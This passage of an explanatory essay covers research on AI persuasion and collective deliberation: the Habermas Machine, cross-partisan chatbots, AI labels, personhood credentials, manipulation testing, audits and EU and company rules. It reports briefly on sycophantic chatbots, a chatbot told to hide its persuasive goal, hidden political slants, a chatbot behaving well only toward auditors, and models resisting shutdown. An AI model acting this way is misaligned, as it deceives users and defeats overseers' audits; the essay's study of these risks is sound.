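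But this reply is weakest for questions that a group must settle together. A voter who is wrong about the state of the bridge, the safety of a vaccine or the count in an election usually suffers almost no personal harm from the mistake, since one vote rarely decides anything. A bad group decision harms everyone, often years later, when people may again disagree about the cause. Everyday experience corrects such beliefs slowly, if at all, so people depend on inspectors, scientists and election officials whom both sides trust.

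A town can also manage with rival newspapers and incompatible histories of itself, as long as nearly everyone accepts a few sources, such as the vote count and the inspection report. The fact that people have never fully agreed is therefore little comfort if AI damages trust in those sources. But if most disagreement is about matters the town never has to act on, it could grow a great deal without affecting the town's decisions.

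## What could protect or improve collective reasoning?

The abilities that make AI persuasive could also help groups reason. A model that can predict which words will persuade one listener can also look for words that a whole group would accept, and it can read thousands of opinions in the time a person chairing a discussion needs to read a few. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree.

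### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. The members of a group never talked to one another. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, they spent about 15 minutes on these steps:

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion and reasons for it.
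2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's paragraph, how that member would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the most successful drafts.
5. The members rank those drafts themselves, and each privately criticises the winner.
6. The system revises the statement in the same way, using the criticisms, and the members choose between the old winner and the new one.

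The simulated election uses a voting rule that prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. Otherwise, four similar drafts that most members liked could lose to one that only a few wanted. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, reports that the election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed.

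Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by making one person in each of 75 groups the mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

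The groups also became less divided. The researchers subtracted the share of members on one side of a question from the share on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. This score rose by about 8 points on average. Since one person crossing over in a group of five changes it by 40, the result is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group:

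8 ÷ 40 = 0.2

The score didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views alone was not enough. But opinions also converged in rounds where the group preferred a human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. The machine's main advantage is that it takes seconds and could handle far more people.

It also didn't simply side with the majority. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. In a citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit stayed the same.

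The machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in the town with the old bridge believes a false rumour about the bridge, the group statement will probably repeat it. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts before they deliberate, and Tessler and colleagues recommend using the machine only as part of a larger process like that.

### From five people to a thousand

The later essay suggests how the method could work for a whole town. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these ten at a time, and finally combine the ten results. Residents could check how their own table's statement had changed at each stage. If the machine instead wrote a single summary for the whole town, nobody could easily tell whether it included opinions that no resident had expressed.

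Repeated summarising could still lose unusual points. If a minority's concern had an 80% chance of surviving each of the three stages, it would reach the final statement only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). According to the essay, a machine searching for wording that a very large group will endorse may also produce something short and bland.

Human attention is another limit, because people still have to read, write and return to the discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want AI to summarise, translate and moderate but not to replace citizens, because people change their preferences and come to understand opponents by taking part. If they are right, people who delegate deliberation to AI save time but lose much of the benefit.

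Some people may not want to take part in deliberations run by AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If such people stayed away, an assembly would no longer represent the public, even if it was run fairly.

### Whose agreement is it?

A group can agree on a statement that its members didn't work out themselves. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, and that a machine built to find consensus may undermine people's freedom to reach their own understanding. Other critics add that endorsing a statement isn't enough, and that people must also be able to trace and dispute how the machine used their words.

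A group of people and AI agents can agree strongly on ideas that come mainly from the AI. In a non-political experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, people and AI agents described the same abstract shape to random partners over 40 rounds. When an eighth of the participants were AI, the group agreed more than an all-human group did, mostly on terms that came from humans, such as "rabbit" and "sit". When three quarters were AI, agreement was about as strong, but the group spoke of triangles and squares, and all the underlying concepts came from the AI. The two groups would look equally successful if judged only by how much they agreed.

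In the Habermas Machine, by contrast, only humans contribute opinions and vote. Tessler and colleagues also checked whether groups in the citizens' assembly moved towards whichever side the machine's statements favoured, and found no significant link. This is reassuring about their own system, which had no side to promote, but it is weak evidence about a system whose owner wants a particular result. Suppose the members would approve equally of "repair the bridge soon" and "repair the bridge when the budget allows". An owner who prefers delay could always show them the second statement without lowering the approval ratings. Letting members see the rejected drafts and correct the machine's predictions about their views would make this harder.

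### Making opponents less hostile

Other researchers use chatbots to change how political opponents see each other. Many people avoid talking to the other side. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) gave American partisans a choice between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and time spent reflecting on their own death. On average, people were willing to think about death for 9.7 minutes to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.1 minutes to avoid a chatbot playing one.

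In another of their five studies, talking with such a chatbot about the environment for ten minutes raised people's warmth towards the other party by 4.3 points out of 100. It also made their beliefs about that party more accurate, whereas manufactured consensus misleads people about what others think. The chatbot playing a Republican was less favourable to green products than real Republicans were, but it still helped Democrats, whose own guesses were even further off. After a similar conversation about immigration, 67% of people chose to talk to a real opponent, compared with 61% in a control group.

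Most of the extra warmth disappeared within a week. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) also found short-lived effects. The researchers varied a chatbot's party and opinion independently, and 1,983 Americans each talked with one version. Compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them, one from the other party that agreed narrowed the gap in participants' warmth toward the two parties by 5.3 points. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, but about three quarters of that came from people liking their own party less. Nearly all the effects had disappeared a month or more later.

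These conversations did not change people's opinions on the issues. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could. The chatbot argued for the middle of a seven-point scale on American support for Ukraine, and reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points on Walter's measure. A significant effect remained after a month. On immigration, the chatbot, paid human persuaders and a plain list of the same arguments each reduced polarisation by about 10 points, so a government that wanted this result could distribute the arguments in a leaflet instead of using a chatbot.

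A government probably should not want a chatbot that moves people to the centre. People would agree more, but their judgment would improve only if the centre happened to be right. The midpoint on Ukraine was to keep American support at its current level, a policy someone could reasonably oppose. In Britain in 1790, such a chatbot would have argued for a compromise between abolishing the slave trade and keeping it.

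People may also become more polite without agreeing more. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that online political replies became less hostile after ChatGPT's release, while their content became more polarised. Measuring only tone would have shown an improvement.

### Labels that say "AI" and labels that say why

Labels on AI-written arguments are supposed to make people more careful with them, but a label that only identifies the author as AI seems to have almost no such effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans policy messages written by AI. They told some people that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7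 points on average, with no significant difference between the labels, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared this kind of label with a fuller one. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that a campaign had supposedly sent, and only the notice on the screen differed:

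| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The simple label probably failed because at least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it. The fuller notice quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to hide its goal. Since people saw all of this together, the experiment can't show which part mattered. The instruction to hide the goal may have alarmed people most. If so, a campaign whose chatbot is open about its goal would lose less persuasive power by publishing its instructions.

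Warnings about flattery have had weaker results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warning banners above a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. Among 2,610 people, those who read that the chatbot was sycophantic trusted it slightly less and were less inclined to use it again, but its advice influenced them about as much as it did without the warning.

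People may stop reading even a good notice after seeing it many times, and a dishonest operator can lie in it or leave it out. Notices therefore work best where somebody can inspect the chatbot's real instructions and punish operators for false notices.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Identity checks address manufactured consensus because they could show readers or the website when ten messages about the bridge come from one author. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the social network X added a test of whether suspicious accounts have human users.

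A more ambitious proposal is the personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person. An issuer gives each person at most one. The holder can prove to a website that they are a person without revealing their identity by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Clear Human Web* (2026) classes these credentials as a concept that nobody has put into use. A related system, World ID, already exists and recognises people by their irises, but its users depend on one private company to enrol them.

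Identity checks limit how many accounts a person can open, but not how much influence a person can buy. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that this limit on accounts holds only if people can't sell or share their credentials. If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, a campaign could have 1,000 "verified" residents for $20,000, which is little compared with the cost of many election campaigns. A credential also doesn't show who wrote a message, since its holder can post whatever a chatbot suggests. Identity checks should make large crowds of fake people more expensive, but they don't stop one popular chatbot from misleading real people.

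### Testing models before release

A company could also test how manipulative a model is before releasing it. Google DeepMind (2026) measures how often a model attempts manipulation and how well it works, in experiments where people talk to the model. Developers can act on such results, as Google did after researchers found that a Gemini model would argue for serious crimes.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels that determine when the company has to respond. These are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. One level covers harmful manipulation, and others cover weapons and cyberattacks. Google tests each new frontier model before its first release and sets lower "alert thresholds" as an early warning. Google also tracks less severe harm at lower levels of ability for some other risks, but not yet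 for manipulation.

The tests could miss the danger for several reasons. A short experiment can't show the effects of using an AI companion for two years, or how many people a campaign will reach. Someone can also make an openly available model more persuasive after its release, as the *Levers* study did with a small one. The company also judges its own results, and frontierrisk's newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

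One rule in the framework fits persuasion particularly badly. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, so its own release adds little danger. But if five companies each reason this way, all five release their models, and the public faces persuasive AI from all of them even though each company thought its own release added little danger.

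### Looking for hidden political steering

Outside audits would look for the error that does most damage in the jury theorem, a slant that one popular chatbot passes on to many voters. An auditor could hold thousands of conversations with the chatbot while posing as ordinary users and look for a pattern. Suppose that a hidden instruction affects one conversation in 1,000. The chance of meeting it at least once in 3,000 conversations is

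1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An auditor can come across a chatbot's persuasion without recognising it. In the field experiment on universal basic income, the persuasion took only a sentence or two, and anyone who read one of those conversations on its own could mistake the persuasion for an ordinary remark. The auditor needs to compare the chatbot's answers with something else, for instance with other chatbots' answers, or with its answers to the same question asked from the opposite political side. When Giannouris and colleagues made such a comparison, the slant was mostly in the wording, so an audit that only listed which facts a chatbot mentioned would have missed most of it.

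A company could also recognise the auditor's accounts and have its chatbot behave well only towards them. Publishing the chatbot's instructions, as xAI promised to do after Grok's remarks about South Africa, helps against secret instructions but not against a slant that comes from training, so auditors would need access to the training records too. Even then, they would have to decide what an unslanted answer is, because one-sided answers may be correct, as when a chatbot tells everyone that a vaccine is safe.

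### An assistant that checks the argument

Wei Dai hoped that AI would eventually separate correct arguments from merely persuasive ones. Parts of this already work. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* cites an experiment in which AI-written criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries. In the conspiracy experiments, a corrective chatbot undid the false beliefs. Marchal and colleagues propose that people should trust an AI adviser only if it has shown its competence and gives answers they can test, with technical records of where information came from.

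An invented example shows what a fairly good checker could do. A persuasive chatbot makes 37 claims in one conversation, of which 7 are false. The checker catches 80% of false claims but also objects to 10% of true ones:

7 × 0.8 ≈ 6 correct warnings

30 × 0.1 = 3 mistaken warnings

The listener avoids most of the falsehoods, but one warning in three is wrong. If she notices, she may start to ignore all the warnings. A checker that looks at one claim at a time would also miss a persuader who uses only true but misleading claims. To catch this, it would have to identify what the argument leaves out, which is much harder to do reliably, especially in ethics.

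An AI that checks persuasive arguments has to make different mistakes from the AI that wrote them, which is less likely if both come from the same company or were trained on the same false articles. People might also use the checker only on arguments they dislike, which would help them keep their opinions whether or not those opinions were well founded.

### The rules in Europe

The European Union has the most specific law. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits a few uses of AI because their risk is unacceptable, as OpenAI explains in guidance for customers. One prohibition covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This might cover a chatbot that uses invented studies to frighten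 a sick person out of treatment, but it does not seem to cover one that argues for lower taxes with accurate statistics.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. This kind of notice made no difference in the British experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but require advertisers to identify political advertisements as political and name their sponsors.

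The EU has a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code therefore treats large-scale manipulation as a danger of the model itself, whereas Article 5 of the Act concerns particular uses.

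### OpenAI's change of course

Companies have been less consistent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the severe risks that the company tracks in its most capable models. The framework now prioritises a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

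The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of risks for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, and called AI's persuasive power in politics "still a contested issue".

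OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which criterion persuasion failed. Persuasion seems least likely to meet the last one, because a society's reasoning would probably decline over years rather than in an instant. That is a weak reason to stop tracking it, since slow damage can also be hard to undo once people no longer trust the sources that could correct them. The replacement also had a gap, since OpenAI acknowledged in its guidelines for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), that its released models did not yet fully follow them.

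OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company has since published to meet the EU code and a Californian law, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that OpenAI assesses and reduces. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks. The company thus covers manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, which suggests that the law can keep a company working on a risk after the company has given it lower priority.

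Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework five months earlier.

### What restriction would cost

Most of these defences would also affect people with a good case. A charity that uses a chatbot to explain what a donation achieves and a health agency that answers questions about vaccines are both trying to persuade. In the British experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr worry that this reaction could extend to the causes being promoted.

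A rule that only honest campaigns obey could even make matters worse. Suppose that true and false arguments are equally persuasive, but that honest campaigns publish their chatbots' instructions, which halves their effect, while dishonest ones publish nothing. The share of AI conversations that must argue for the truth if beliefs are to improve then rises from 50% to

1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) ≈ 67%

Rules about accuracy require someone to decide what is accurate. It is easy to check the age of a bridge but hard to predict the effects of a tax that no country has tried. In the election experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims, so even a fair rule would have blocked more of that side's claims. Many of that side's voters would probably have called it censorship and trusted the fact-checkers less. An unfair rule would be worse, since a government that can ban misleading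 arguments can also ban correct ones that embarrass it. Barnes also warned that a standard of truth can make today's mistakes permanent.

Rules against concealment avoid part of this difficulty. A court can find out whether a campaign invented a journalist or hid who was paying for a chatbot without deciding whether the campaign's arguments are right. Listeners then know whose arguments they are hearing, and opponents can answer them. But some people have good reasons to hide who they are. An engineer at the firm that maintains a town's bridge, for example, might warn the town about it only if nobody can find out who she is.
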